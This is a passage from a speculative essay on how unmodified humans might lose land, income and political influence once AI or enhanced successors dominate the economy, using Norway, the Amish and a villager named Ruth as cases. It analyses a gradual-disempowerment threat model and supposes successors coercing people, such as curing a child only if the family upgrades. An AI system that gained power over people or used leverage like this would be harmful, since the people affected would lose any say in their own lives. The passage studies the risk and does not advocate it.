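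Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test. Several give their citizens generous benefits and very little say in government, which fits the third step. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That is some reason to think institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway still depends on its citizens to run its hospitals and oil platforms.

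The process would be harder on people who refuse upgrades, because others could escape it. Ruth might find useful work again as a posthuman, so she would have a strong reason to upgrade even if no one tried to persuade her. Moravec's uploaded traders gave up their humanity for much the same reason.

The Extropians had considered this possibility for the Amish too. Hallgrimsson suggested that, besides the shortage of room, the Amish might disappear because nobody bought their products or made the equipment they needed. Lorrey answered that Amish goods sell at a premium because they are handmade and have a reputation for quality, and that the Amish always pay in full and in cash for rugged equipment that lasts many years. Grigg also expected a strong market for Amish products in a posthuman world, "as long as were not all uploads". That is a large exception, since uploads would have little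 use for physical goods such as furniture.

Prices might be a problem even if unmodified humans could still sell what they make. Suppose the economy doubles every year while a village's income stays the same. After twenty years, the village's share of the economy is about a millionth of what it was. Its people may still eat well if food has become cheap, but land near the Sun is limited, and the other bidders for it are about a million times richer. A farmer who owns her field doesn't have to sell it, but she may be unable to pay the tax on it or buy another field for her second child. The law might protect her property, but unmodified humans would be losing influence over the law.

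*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of these gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI goes on improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. That assumption is questionable because, for a while, millions of people who lose their jobs still have votes and governments still need human police and soldiers. A crisis might therefore halt the process early enough for people to change course, though it might also go badly for them. The objection is more useful now than it would be to Ruth, because in a world with successors, AI or enhanced people have already become more powerful than humanity.

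People in her position could try to need less. The Amish come closer to this than most of us, though they still buy steel and propane from outsiders. A village with its own land, seeds, tools and skills would need little from successors except to be left alone. Successors could also give it an endowment at the start instead of an allowance each year. They would then have to take something away to pressure the village, rather than just stop paying. A successor could still take the endowment back, but it would clearly be breaking its promise, and any guardian with orders to prevent theft would have a reason to stop it.

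Medicine is the hardest thing to do without. *miniscule probabilities* counts health care, education and a basic income among the things people need to consent without duress. Suppose a village makes everything it needs except a cure for childhood leukaemia, and the successor cures only children whose families upgrade. Nearly every parent of a sick child will agree, although nobody has lied to or threatened them. If the successor cures children without requiring an upgrade, their parents can go on refusing, but they will need its help again the next time a child falls ill.
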